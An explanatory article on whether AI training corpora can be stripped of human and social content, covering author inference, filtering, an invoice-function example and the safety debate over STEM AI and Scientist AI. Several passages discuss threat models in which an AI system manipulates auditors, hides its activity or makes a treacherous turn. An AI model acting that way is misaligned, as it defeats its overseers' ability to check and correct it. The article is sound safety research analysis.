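# Human and Social Content in Technical Training Data

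## Technical training text and the question of removing people from it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers train it on a corpus, a very large body of existing text. Much of that text is technical, and a collection of code, mathematics, scientific papers, programmers' forum posts or software documentation is called a technical corpus. People wrote nearly all of this material, and it contains a good deal of information about them, including their names, the departments they reported to and their deadlines. "Human and social content" means anything in a text that carries information about people, organisations, or their motives and incentives.

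Some AI safety researchers have proposed training systems only on technical material, so that the systems learn little about people. Judging this proposal requires knowing how models learn facts about people from text, even though nobody sets out to teach them those facts.

### How prediction picks up the author

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed text, describes the task as predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and puts modern corpora at trillions of tokens. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable in future predictions. The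 penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

Next-token training does not separate the subject of a text from its circumstances. A model can lower its loss by using any information that changes which token is likely to come next. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives the example of a scene set in a bar, where a model that looked only at the last few words would miss the setting and treat "three course menu" as a plausible continuation. The paper treats each document as having a hidden context that changes which words are likely.

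The author is part of that context. Take a corpus in which half the programmers write variable names like `totalPrice` and half like `total_price`. A model that ignores authorship gives each style a probability of one half whenever a two-word name comes up, and its penalty for the choice of style (with logarithms to base two) is one bit every time. A model that has worked out the author's habit from the first ten lines gets the style right nearly always, so its penalty falls close to zero. In general form, with the sum running over all possible authors:

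P(next token | text so far) = Σ P(author | text so far) × P(next token | author, text so far)

The first factor on the right is an estimate of who is writing. A network doesn't have to compute this sum explicitly, but if it predicts as well as the formula, it behaves as though it had made that estimate.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this on an invented encyclopedia with three types of author. The first type believed one set of propositions, the second believed a different set, and the third believed both sets, including the contradictions between them. He generated 10,000 documents of ten propositions each, with no label for the author, and trained a small network on them. A linear readout of the network's internal state at the fifth token recovered the author's type with 98% accuracy. This state also affected what the network wrote. When he set the starting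 state to the average for the first type of author, the network produced that type's propositions 89% of the time.

This is a toy example, and Andreas says that real models do not infer authors so cleanly. He also describes a less artificial case from 2017, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single unit in the network predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. A human model is a system's internal representation of how people think, judge and behave, and in that sense both networks had one, though a very limited one.

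Researchers have also tried telling the model where each text comes from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that pretraining goes faster when each document's web address is placed before its text. Scrambled addresses worked equally well, which suggests that grouping documents by origin is what helped. But *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that the gains vary by task, that the method does not lower pretraining loss, and that models trained with metadata are worse at inferring a document's hidden context from a short prompt. A model trained without metadata has to infer a text's origin from the text itself, and ordinary pretraining apparently gives it a lot of practice.

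The largest current models can often identify a writer from a single text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models one text, with no web access or list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 identified at least one author for 46% of papers from arXiv, an archive where scientists post papers, often before peer review. All of those papers appeared after the model's training data ended, so it cannot have memorised them. Accuracy depended on how much of a writer's earlier work was probably in the model's pretraining data. Another Anthropic model could not identify the writer of any of the 91 short stories whose authors were unfamiliar to it.

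### Where technical text comes from

Public code repositories supply the largest part of technical training text. Hugging Face's dataset *The Stack v3* holds code in 770 languages from 224 million GitHub repositories. The raw files may still contain e-mail addresses, credentials and other personal data that programmers left in public view. For the smaller version that it recommends for training, Hugging Face used a detector to find names, e-mail addresses, passwords and keys, and replaced them with placeholders. It warns in the documentation that "Detection is imperfect". The record for each repository also still includes the owner's username, which model developers can choose to leave out of training.

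Technical training text includes years of conversation between people as well as code. Kandpal and colleagues drew on arXiv, which holds over 2.4 million articles, and on StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. They also included GitHub discussions of faults and proposed changes, public chat logs from the Ubuntu operating system's community going back to 2004, and the design documents in which Python's developers argue for new features. For *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), the BigCode project, an open research collaboration, included code documentation and notebooks that mix code with commentary. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) describes a corpus that reverses the safety proposal by masking the code and keeping what developers write around it on GitHub, Stack Overflow, arXiv and the project-tracking tool Jira.

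### Traces, filters and ablations

Human content takes two forms, and removal affects them very differently. An explicit trace is stated in words, such as a name, an acknowledgement or a complaint about a deadline. An implicit trace is unstated, but a reader can infer it, for instance from coding style, naming or the choice of problem. Implicit traces provide most of the view that Len Shustek of the Computer History Museum describes in a remark quoted by Zacchiroli (2026) in a lecture on preserving source code: "Source code provides a view into the mind of the designer."

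Filtering means removing material from a corpus before training, using a fixed rule or a classifier (a small model that sorts text into categories). The forget domain is the subject the filter is meant to keep the model from learning (here, people), and the retain domain is the subjects the model should still learn (here, programming and science).

Precision and recall measure how well a filter works. Precision is the share of flagged text that is unwanted, and recall is the share of unwanted text that the filter flags. Suppose 100 files in a batch of 1,000 contain human content, and a filter flags 120 files, 90 of them correctly. Its precision is 90 out of 120, or 75%, and its recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The filter removes 30 harmless files and lets 10 unwanted ones reach the model. Tightening it to catch those 10 would usually remove more harmless files too, so someone has to decide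 which error matters more.

Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe making such a decision in *UltraData-Code* for a different purpose, using a classifier that marks algorithm-rich code files to keep. They accepted a cut-off only if at least 85% of the kept files were correctly selected and at least 80% of the algorithm-rich files were kept, then ranked the cut-offs that passed by a score that favours precision. A language model and some hand-written patterns produced the labels used to check the classifier, so the 85% measures agreement with those labels. A filter for human content would have the same weakness, probably in a worse form, since people agree less about what counts as human content than about what counts as a sorting routine.

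To find out whether removal does harm, researchers use an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient and measures what changes. Removing a tenth of the corpus means the model trains on either less text or replacement text, and either can itself affect the result. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, tested the effect of code in two ways. In one series, they held the total at 132 billion tokens and replaced some of the prose with code. In the other, they kept 132 billion tokens of prose, added code, and compared the results with models trained on the same total amount of prose alone. They did not remove the comments from the code and left the effect of doing so to later work, though they suspected that pairing a block of code with a plain description of it helps a model considerably.

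### An invoice function in three steps

The following function is invented, but most programmers will have seen something like it. It checks whether a company may pay an invoice. Invoices below 5,000 need one approval, and invoices of 5,000 or more need approval from two different people.

```python
def approve_invoice(invoice, employee, manager):
    # skip the tax check until legal signs off, client demo is Friday
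    if invoice.total < 5000:
        return employee.approve(invoice)
    if employee == manager:
        return False
    return employee.approve(invoice) and manager.approve(invoice)
```

The line that begins with `#` is a comment, which the computer ignores. From this explicit trace, a reader learns that the company has a legal department that can hold things up, that a client is coming on Friday, and that somebody under pressure chose to show unfinished work and tell colleagues about it, but perhaps not the client.

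Deleting the comment doesn't change how the function runs, but it removes the client, the lawyers and the Friday deadline. A reader can still infer some social facts from the identifiers, the names that the programmer gave to functions and variables, such as `employee`, `manager` and `approve`. They show that the organisation has ranks, that it supervises spending, and that a manager's consent carries authority that an employee's alone does not. The deletion also removes the only sign that a tax check is missing, so the function now looks finished to a programmer. A careful editor would have kept the words "tax check missing" and cut the rest, but a filter that deletes whole comments cannot do that.

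**Replace the identifiers.** Swap every name for an arbitrary one, consistently across the whole program, and the computer still does the same thing:

```python
def f(a, b, c):
    if a.p < 5000:
        return b.q(a)
    if b == c:
        return False
    return b.q(a) and c.q(a)
```

*NatGen* (2022) uses a standard distinction in programming research between a formal channel in code, which the machine executes, and a natural channel of names and comments, which programmers use to understand one another. The natural channel is now empty, but the code still has the threshold of 5,000 and the rule that above it two different parties must both approve. The implicit trace has survived, but a reader needs some idea of people to pick it up. Someone who knows how companies work would guess that the rule is a control on spending, put there because a person acting alone might make a mistake or steal,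 while someone who knew nothing about companies might just as well suppose that `b` and `c` are two sensors that have to agree before a valve opens.

The programmer's loss is much larger than at the first step, because the function no longer shows what it is for. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, replaced the names in a program that plays the game Minesweeper. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, recognised the game with the original names, but with the names replaced it described grid updates line by line without identifying their overall purpose. Across a set of such programs, the scores for its summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100 (GPT-4o also did the marking, so the exact figures deserve some caution). Its score dropped only from 73.4 to 70.1 on solutions to programming-contest problems, where names are already short and the algorithm itself shows the purpose.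 The invoice function is clearly more like the Minesweeper program than these contest solutions.

**Remove the structure.** What still points to people is the threshold and the two-party rule, so the last step is to take those out:

```python
def f(a, b):
    return b.q(a)
```

A reader can no longer infer anything about an organisation from this version, but the function doesn't work either, because it lets one person approve an invoice of any size. The function existed to compute who may approve what, and that rule was also a fact about the company, so no edit can remove the fact and keep the function working.

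### Two questions

The example distinguishes two easily confused questions: whether developers can remove the human content from technical text, and whether a model trained on the remaining text would still have technical ability.

The answer to the first question depends on what "remove" has to achieve. If the aim is only to delete comments and mask names, a developer can check the result by searching the files. If the aim is to leave a model unable to infer how organisations work, which is far more ambitious, the developer has to test what the trained model can work out rather than search the files. The second question calls for ablations, and its answer may differ by skill. For example, a model could still solve contest problems but become poor at explaining what a business program is for.

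A filter's success at removing people can also hide a failure to preserve technical content, and the reverse. A filter that threw out every file with a trace of a person in it might leave too little to learn programming from. If a filter instead missed nearly all such files, technical ability would be unaffected, and a developer who looked only at coding scores would conclude that removing people does not reduce technical ability, even though the filter had removed very few of them.

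## The case for training on technical material alone

In their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argued that AI safety work relied too heavily on machines that understand people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published the essay. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work. What people want is hard to write down, so most practical plans for a safe AGI have the system learn it from what people say, do and approve of. In one such plan, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards the side the judge prefers. Kumar and Garrabrant asked for more practical work on systems that do without human models, alongside the existing plans.

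Kumar and Garrabrant say little about training data in their essay. Near the end, they suggest that an AI trained in a program-generated virtual environment would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video that people made. A technical corpus falls somewhere between the two, since people wrote it. Anyone who proposes training on code and papers alone is therefore applying Kumar and Garrabrant's reasons to a weaker measure than the one they had in mind.

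### Independent audits

Kumar and Garrabrant's first argument concerns testing. Suppose engineers ask an AGI to design the public transport for a new city. They test the system on invented city data, then on stranger invented data, and each time the design looks sensible and comes with good supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the engineers should trust the design more if the system has no model of people. A system that models people may have produced a design suited to winning the engineers' approval, and that approval is the only test available.

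Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Say that half of a system's designs are good and that the engineers approve 90% of the good ones. If the system knows about transport and nothing about engineers, its bad designs have ordinary, visible faults, and the engineers approve only 10% of them. The probability that an approved design is good is then

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%

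Now take a system that has learned what engineers like to see. Its bad designs look much better, and 80% of them pass:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%

Before the audit the engineers had a 50% chance of a good design, and after it they have 53%, so they have learned almost nothing. (The sum assumes that both systems produce equally many good designs. A system that understands passengers might produce more of them, and Kumar and Garrabrant concede that transport is an awkward task to specify without mentioning people.)

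They state the point in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For two quantities X and Y it is

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. If a system models people, its outputs share more information with the judgement of the people who check them, so the check is less independent. Taken literally this measure is too coarse. A good designer and a good judge also share a lot of information, because both know what makes a bus route work, and that does no harm. The harm comes from information about the judge's mistakes. Garrabrant said in 2021 that he had not meant mutual information as the actual test, and that the right concept might not exist yet.

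Leaving out human models does not fully protect the audit. If the engineers reject a strange design, repair the system and try again, they are selecting for systems whose faults they fail to notice. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it acts only when people audit and debug, whereas in a system that models its judges, the system's own optimisation applies it far more often. They compare human modelling to studying past exam papers instead of the material, so that as the score rises, it becomes a worse measure of what the student knows.

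### Bugs, manipulation and minds

The second argument assumes that researchers have a sound theory of safe AGI but make a mistake in implementing it. The mistake will change how some of the system's behaviour depends on its knowledge, in ways nobody planned. Kumar and Garrabrant would prefer that knowledge to have little to do with human preferences. Their toy example is a goal with the wrong sign, which makes the system minimise what it should maximise. A puzzle-solver with this fault would fail at puzzles, while a system designed to promote human wellbeing would act to reduce it.

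OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a small accident of this kind. Researchers were adjusting a language model using ratings from people when a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward, so that training favoured whatever the raters disliked. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of a penalty meant to keep the output close to ordinary language, so the text stayed fluent. Because the raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote only that. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the run had finished.

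The accident fits the argument well, because the ratings recorded what people found worst and one wrong sign turned that record into a training target. But the ratings entered after pretraining, so a developer who removed every mention of people from the pretraining corpus and then used human ratings would still be exposed to the same bug.

If a system cares about what people care about, a hostile party can also gain leverage over it by threatening those things. This risk, too, comes more from the system's values than from what it has read.

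What a system reads about people matters most for manipulation. A system that goes wrong might look for holes in its security, hide its activity or persuade its operators to go along with it, and a good psychological model of them would help it do all of this. Kumar and Garrabrant write, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." They mean that a small error in building a system that models humans could produce one that manipulates them.

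Their last two arguments rest on a more speculative idea, that modelling a person closely may create something person-like. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for mistreating beings that exist only inside a computation, such as a simulated person who can feel pain. A system that models people in detail seems more likely to create such beings than one that models proteins. Modelling people may also produce unexpected agents inside the system. Predicting a person who pursues goals can turn into a search over processes that would behave the same way, and some of those processes pursue goals too. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling raises this second risk only slightly.

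Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an older proposal motivated by several of these worries. (A genie, in Bostrom's terminology, is an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user.) A behaviorist genie can understand physical objects and technology without restriction, but it may model minds only with a short list of approved, simple models. This is meant to prevent mind crime and the manipulation of programmers, to stop the AI from reasoning about distant superintelligences, and to make self-improvement harder. Because the restriction applies to the AI's reasoning and not to its training text, it requires a reliable way to detect every attempt to model a person or anything people have affected, which includes most of a city and all of a code repository.

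### Hubinger's STEM AI

The proposal closest to training on technical material alone is STEM AI, named after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Hubinger (2020) described it in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, a year after Kumar and Garrabrant's essay. Developers train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to make sure that it isn't reasoning about anything outside those subjects. Hubinger cites Kumar and Garrabrant for the motive and writes that, without complex models of human behaviour, the system could not trick people to nearly the same extent.

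So he never relied on the choice of data alone, and his data had less human and social content than most technical corpora. An abstract problem, such as a theorem to prove, can be stated without acknowledgements or arguments about deadlines, but a repository or forum thread usually includes them.

Hubinger judged all eleven proposals by the same four criteria, and STEM AI did poorly on the first, outer alignment, which is whether people would be happy with a model that truly pursued its training objective. He thought the best possible STEM AI would probably be hostile, because almost any goal, including solving physics problems, is easier to reach with more resources and no interference. This conclusion doesn't depend on the system knowing anything about people beforehand. The proposal could still work if something stopped that kind of optimisation from arising in practice.

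Inner alignment is the question of whether training produces a model that pursues the intended objective. Hubinger pointed out that a model that considers only what is inside the sandbox could still create other models that consider what is outside it. He saw two ways to prevent this. Developers could try to stop the model from running any optimisation of its own, or they could make sure that any optimisation it runs is myopic, meaning that it meets a fixed standard at each step and ignores later consequences. He hoped that the absence of human models would help in either case, since modelling an agent tends to make a model more agent-like. The restriction on data makes a second safeguard easier to enforce but, on his account, cannot replace it.

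The other two criteria concern competitiveness. A method is competitive to train if a leading team could use it without losing its lead. Hubinger left open whether this method would be. He pointed to progress on theorem proving and protein folding, but nobody knew how these techniques would scale on hard problems compared with language modelling. His example of successful language modelling was still GPT-2.

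He was torn on performance, meaning whether the finished system would do the jobs people want from advanced AI. Confining it to technical problems could rule out a great many uses, but a system that could fold proteins or develop nanotechnology might cure major illnesses and produce larger gains than any other form of advanced AI. He most doubted its use for alignment research, because STEM AI's safety comes from not thinking about people at all, and aligning an AI with people requires thinking about them. He regarded it as the only one of the eleven proposals that could not do this work. Its inventions might even make dangerous AI easier to build without making it any safer, although he thought that a heavy focus on something like whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a person's brain on a computer) might reduce the problem.

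### Excluding the whole subject

Garrabrant returned to the question in February 2021, in a conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. He made three claims, all of them hedged. It may be possible to build a very capable AI that works on physics and similar subjects without modelling people. Such a system may be much easier to align, to which he gave a "moderate" probability. And it may be enough to get the world through the dangerous period, for which his probability was small but, he thought, not negligible. Even the conjunction of all three seemed to him likely enough to deserve a lot of attention. (Shah was more pessimistic about each claim, though not by much, and preferred to improve human oversight.)

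Garrabrant illustrated the third claim with an example he called silly, in which the system works out how to scan brains and turn Jupiter into a computer, and an enormous committee of simulated people then thinks through what to do next. Human values would still have to be reintroduced at some point, and the system would only provide a safer way to do that.

Garrabrant had also changed his mind about the main reason for the proposal. In 2019 the phrase "close to manipulation" suggested that a system might slip from modelling people into manipulating them. He still believed that, but he now put more weight on what an overseer can see from outside. He guessed that with twenty years of serious effort, researchers might learn to tell whether a superintelligent system is reasoning about physics or about people. He saw no hope of telling whether a system is modelling its overseers to help them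 or to manipulate them. The workable rule, then, is that the system may think about better transistors, but any reasoning about people counts as a violation, whatever its purpose.

He acknowledged that this has a drawback. A system that doesn't learn how to reason from people has to find its own methods by something like evolution, and these may be alien and hard to inspect. He wasn't sure which danger was greater and wanted research on both. A technical corpus would change the balance between them, because papers and code are full of worked human reasoning. A model trained on them has less to invent, but it also learns something about the people who did the reasoning.

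Garrabrant would also have preferred to exclude reasoning about agents in general, which he considered dangerous too, though less so. He worried that no very powerful system could do without it.

### How much removal each argument needs

Kumar and Garrabrant treat the choice as close to all or nothing. They write that developers should model people very well if doing so is a good idea, and not at all if it is a bad one. No filter is likely to remove all human content, so it matters which of the arguments still hold when a developer has removed most of it.

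| Argument | What would have to be absent | Does partial removal help? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Knowledge of how the auditors judge | Yes, if it reaches that knowledge |
| Manipulation | A psychological model good enough to exploit | Yes, until the system can relearn it |
| Reversed sign | Human preferences in the goal | Little, since a rough idea of what people hate may be enough |
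| Threats | Human values in the goal | Little, since ratings can put them back |
| Mind crime | Models detailed enough to matter morally | Yes, below some unknown level of detail |
| Unexpected agents | Prediction of goal-directed people | Somewhat, though the risk is small to begin with |
| Oversight of reasoning | All reasoning about people while the system works | Hardly |

Whether the audit argument supports partial removal depends largely on which human content is removed. The people who check a technical system are mostly engineers and scientists. Novels and celebrity news reveal little about how they judge a design, but code reviews and discussions of proposed changes, which are standard in technical corpora, show what reviewers object to and what they miss. A developer could remove nine-tenths of the human content from a general corpus and still keep the tenth that best describes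 the auditors.

Imperfect filtering does the most damage to Garrabrant's oversight argument, the one he came to consider the strongest. His alarm is useful only if ordinary work never sets it off. But a model completing the invoice function from the previous section, with its `employee`, its `manager` and its rule about two approvals, must legitimately represent something about people to do so sensibly. The overseers must then decide whether its thought about a manager is harmless, which is the judgement the proposal was supposed to spare them. The alarm might stay quiet on pure mathematics, but business software would set it off constantly, and a threshold high enough to prevent that would also let some scheming through.

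Hubinger's proposal contains both standards. The benefit he describes, that the system would be less able to trick people, is a matter of degree, but the guarantee depends on the system not modelling people at all. A developer who can only reduce this modelling may claim some of the benefit but not the guarantee.

### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports on a later project, *Deep Ignorance*, whose researchers filtered out dangerous technical knowledge, such as material related to bioweapons, but kept human and social content. The resulting models were less able to produce harmful information and did about as well on most other tasks. This gives some support to filtering as a safety measure, but human content would be harder to remove, because traces of people are nearly everywhere, while material on bioweapons is concentrated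 in relatively few documents.

The other approach keeps human writing in the training data but changes how the system learns from it. *The Case for Scientist AI* (2026), from the non-profit research organisation LawZero, proposes sorting all training text into two categories. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven mathematical results go in as facts. Everything else goes in as a record of who said what, where and when, and the system has to estimate from the evidence whether the statement is true. The comment in the invoice function would become a record that a certain programmer wrote that the tax check could wait. Hubinger would have allowed roughly the first category into his sandbox and kept out the second. To judge whether claims in the second category are true, a system needs a fairly good model of why people say things.

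LawZero expects safety to come from the system's incentives rather than from ignorance of people. Developers would train it only to estimate probabilities, by explaining human text rather than imitating it, and would give it no incentive to influence events through its predictions. If that works, detailed knowledge of people does much less harm, because the system would use it only for prediction. If it fails, auditors face the problem in Kumar and Garrabrant's transport example with a system that has learned about people in detail.

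## The case against removing human content

Critics make two objections to training on technical material alone. Some doubt that developers can remove the human and social content, at least without ruining the system they want to build. Others think developers shouldn't remove it even if they can, because removal wrongs the people who wrote the material or gives censors a tool. Better filters would weaken the practical objection but make the moral one more pressing.

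### Traces in the task itself

Kumar and Garrabrant, who made the proposal respectable, also raised much of the practical objection to it. *Thoughts on Human Models* lists several reasons why human models are hard to avoid. The most important one for training text is what they call implicit human models. Even a task that seems independent of people carries at least a little information about why somebody set it. The city transit system is an obvious example. Less obviously, a puzzle collection also contains information about the people who made it.

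Suppose a developer trains a model on ten thousand logic puzzles and deletes every name and instruction. Every puzzle has exactly one solution, the hard ones come late in each set, and none takes a person more than an hour. A model that predicts such puzzles well will pick up these regularities, which are facts about what people enjoy and how long they can concentrate. There is no sentence for a filter to delete, because the information lies in which puzzles somebody chose to write. A code repository is similar. If programmers have rewritten everything around a certain function for ten years and never touched the function, a reader can guess that a lot of people depend on it. (Kumar and Garrabrant point to research by Rohin Shah and others on recovering preferences from the state in which people have left the world.)

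One reply is that a little leakage of information about people may not matter. Garrabrant's later example of a system without human models was a program that plays Go. Such a program can learn by playing against itself, and it learns almost nothing about people even though people invented the rules. Similarly, knowing that people like puzzles with one solution wouldn't help a system flatter an auditor.

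*Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, a 2021 post, considers a system that developers train to answer questions honestly, but that may instead learn to predict what a human would say because that is easier. Hiding facts about humans might prevent this. The post accepts that moderate leakage could be fine, but objects that the method amounts to security through obscurity, since its safety depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from increasingly sophisticated systems. It also argues that in one version of the problem, the examples of good answers used in training contain enough information to infer how humans see the world, so cleaning the pretraining corpus would not keep that information from the system.

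### What a system loses without a model of people

Kumar and Garrabrant also concede that useful tasks are hard to specify without a model of people, because written instructions leave out things that everybody takes for granted. For a system with no concept of theft, deleting the second approval is a good way to make the invoice function from the first section run faster, and few programmers would think to forbid it. Developers therefore prefer to have the system infer what they mean, and it is hard to see how it could do that without modelling them.

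Kumar and Garrabrant's partial remedy is to keep the human part of the work outside the machine. People would turn a useful task into a well-specified one that doesn't mention them, and an algorithm would supply the feedback instead of a human rater, as a proof checker already does for theorems. But they admit that somebody must then get from solved theorems to a better future, and that giving people a superintelligent theorem prover doesn't obviously achieve it.

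Shah gave a more general version of the difficulty in his comments on the essay. A developer has to pick out the desired behaviour from a huge space of possibilities. Each bit of information halves that space, so n bits single out one behaviour among 2ⁿ. If there are 2²⁰ possible transit plans, about a million, and physics and the budget supply 14 bits, 64 (2⁶) plans remain. The other six bits concern things like how far passengers will walk and which delays they will tolerate. A general rule such as "prefer plans with little impact" supplies only a few bits. On this view, the most useful systems are those that obtain and correctly interpret the most bits about what humans want, and they also understand humans well enough to bring back every danger the proposal was meant to avoid.

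People could read the 64 plans and choose one, so the machine wouldn't need the last six bits of information, which are used to choose among them. But people couldn't read 64 million plans. This approach works best when little of the information needed is about people, as in predicting a protein's shape, which a laboratory can check by measurement.

Shah thought that systems without human models were probably feasible technically but not strategically, because a developer who accepts a weaker system will lose to one who doesn't. He made exceptions for very strong global coordination and for a single developer so far ahead that it didn't need to build the most useful system.

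The essay's last concession is that developers may want to copy certain human ways of thinking because they work well, and that those ways of thinking may carry human preferences in a form that is hard to separate. Shah and Garrabrant spent much of their February 2021 conversation on this point.

### Shah's bet

Shah put human modelling on a scale from 0 to 10 and claimed that a system's position on it depends mainly on what developers want the system to do, and less on where the feedback comes from. He defended iterated amplification, a method in which AI helpers assist human experts and a new system learns from the result. He thought a physics system built this way could be extremely capable without knowing much about people, while a system for selling things would need to know a great deal about them, whoever trained it.

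If he is right, what a model is trained on matters less than what task it is given. A developer could remove the human content from a repository, then ask the model to write booking software for a hospital, and the task would still reward the model for working out what doctors and patients are like.

He agreed that superhuman scientific work without human models was almost certainly possible in some areas, and gave AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, as an example. But he would probably bet against good reasoning across science in general without them, because learning to reason from people seemed to him so much easier than an evolution-like search that it would usually win.

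Garrabrant answered that developers can use what they know about good decisions without running an evolutionary process or feeding in records of people deciding. He doubted that there is much more to learn from how humans actually make decisions than from their ideas about how they should make them. Shah disagreed, but without much confidence.

Their exchange does not apply neatly to a technical corpus, because such a corpus already contains worked human reasoning. Neither man addressed the narrower question of whether a model still learns to reason from that corpus after a filter has removed traces of the people who did the reasoning. A language model that does good science after training on the open internet cannot settle the bet either, because it learned from people.

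Shah also worried about safety. He mostly accepted that a system somewhat smarter than humans, but ignorant of them, would be lower-risk, because it could hardly manage a treacherous turn (behaving well until it is strong enough to stop doing so). He did not accept this for arbitrarily intelligent systems. A system with goals would have reason to acquire resources, and therefore to study the outside world, and it might learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on the approach forever. Overall, Shah rated iterated amplification as more than a hundred times more likely to work than this approach.

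### Feedback on the answer and feedback on the method

Shah conceded a point about feedback, which can address either a result, such as whether an equation's solution is correct, or the process that led to it, such as whether the steps were sensible. Garrabrant argued that people oversee the process in methods like iterated amplification and debate, and that this oversight brings in the richness of being human even when the task itself doesn't involve it.

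In Shah's stronger version of the argument, results can be fairly independent of people, but judgements about process probably can't be, because nobody has found a clean, human-independent way to make them. They therefore contain a good deal of information about the judges, which the system will pick up. He provisionally accepted this for physics, guessing that feedback on process might increase the human information tenfold, a number he said he had made up. For a sales system, he thought it would add about 1%, since the task already involves people so heavily. Garrabrant agreed that the added information would be small in that case but still thought it would bring the system closer to manipulation.

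Developers could grade only a system's answers and ignore how it reached them. Neither man liked this, since feedback on process is much of the reason for using these training methods, and a system that gets right answers by unknown means is hard to trust. But feedback on process also teaches the system about the people overseeing it, even as it makes the system's reasoning easier to oversee.

Technical corpora contain feedback from both automatic tests and people. A function may pass an automatic test, a result that contains very little information about people. A colleague may then write that the function is confusing and that the next person will break it. Deleting the colleague's comment to remove human content also removes a lesson in how to program.

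### Programmers who want their names kept

A perfect filter would solve most of the practical problems I have described so far, but it would not satisfy Justine Tunney, a programmer who gives her software away under a permissive licence.

In *AI Training Shouldn't Erase Authorship*, Tunney (2024) explains that respect is her reward for her work. When people see her name at the top of a source file, they remember that she helped them, which makes it easier for her to earn a living. Although she had put her name on thousands of public files, Anthropic's assistant, Claude, could not tell her what sort of code she had written and identified her as a political activist because of a protest she had attended 13 years earlier. She suspects that developers treat authors' names as personal data and remove them while keeping the code, which she compares to keeping the calculus textbooks and erasing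 Newton.

One model's failure to produce a name is weak evidence for that suspicion, since the name may still have been in its training text. But the practice does exist. Hugging Face uses placeholders in The Stack v3 to protect privacy, and many people whose details appear in public code never wanted an audience. A filter that looks for names can't distinguish people who want credit, as Tunney does, from people who want their names removed.

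A developer could publish a list of contributors alongside the model, which would preserve some credit without teaching the model anything. That wouldn't satisfy Tunney, who wants Claude itself to know and remember that she helped it. She also hopes that AI will trace where ideas came from and bring unsung contributors to light, which a model with no information about people could not do. Someone worried mainly about manipulation could compromise by keeping the credits and removing the arguments, because a name alone reveals very little about how a person thinks.

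### Filters in a censor's hands

Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that alignment methods, which make AI systems behave as somebody intends, work equally well for people with bad intentions. Filtering the pretraining corpus is the hardest of these methods to misuse because it requires very large computing resources and access to the whole training process, but it also changes a model most deeply. If information never enters the corpus, the model can't produce it unless someone supplies it later. Keyword lists are enough to remove a particular event, and classifiers can remove a more abstract idea or a point of view.

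Ball and Hackemann's main example is a 2024 *Financial Times* report that described Chinese AI companies filtering out "problematic" information and compiling lists of forbidden keywords. They add that censorship also affects models whose developers never intended it. Some Western models give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, which they attribute to the Chinese government's influence on the available text.

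Their paper doesn't discuss technical corpora, but a good filter for human and social content would be the kind of powerful classifier that worries them. It would have to recognise motives, grievances and complaints about organisations in any wording. Someone could probably adapt it to remove only complaints about one ministry, using new labelled examples.

Ball and Hackemann don't conclude that alignment research should stop. They want developers to open their methods and data to independent auditors, and they want enough competing models that users can go elsewhere. They also consider the objection that governments have simpler tools, such as banning a model, and that courts in liberal democracies would restrain abuse. They answer that many countries lack laws against such abuse, and that the US Constitution may even protect a company that slants its own model.

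Disclosing the filtering makes a large difference. Nobody is deceived when a model sold for proving theorems cannot discuss politics. The danger is greater if a developer uses the same filter on a general assistant without telling users.

### Marking claims instead of deleting them

Both moral objections lose some of their force if developers keep human statements and label them. This is part of Scientist AI, the LawZero project from the previous section. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) describes the project's current form and calls the labelling step epistemic contextualization. The labels distinguish factual observations from communication acts, which are records of who said what.

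Even a scientific theory is recorded as a communication act if it reaches the system through someone's writing. If a flat-Earth society claims that the Earth accelerates upward, the record that it made this claim is true even though the claim is false. The statement "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is either true or false, although "Hello!" on its own is neither.

The system then has to explain the records. Whenever a source asserts X, training must include "X is true" among the possible explanations, and the system estimates its probability. Suppose a function's documentation claims that it handles leap years correctly. Say that half of such functions do, that programmers make the claim for 90% of the correct ones, and that they also make it for 30% of the faulty ones. Then

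P(correct | claim) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

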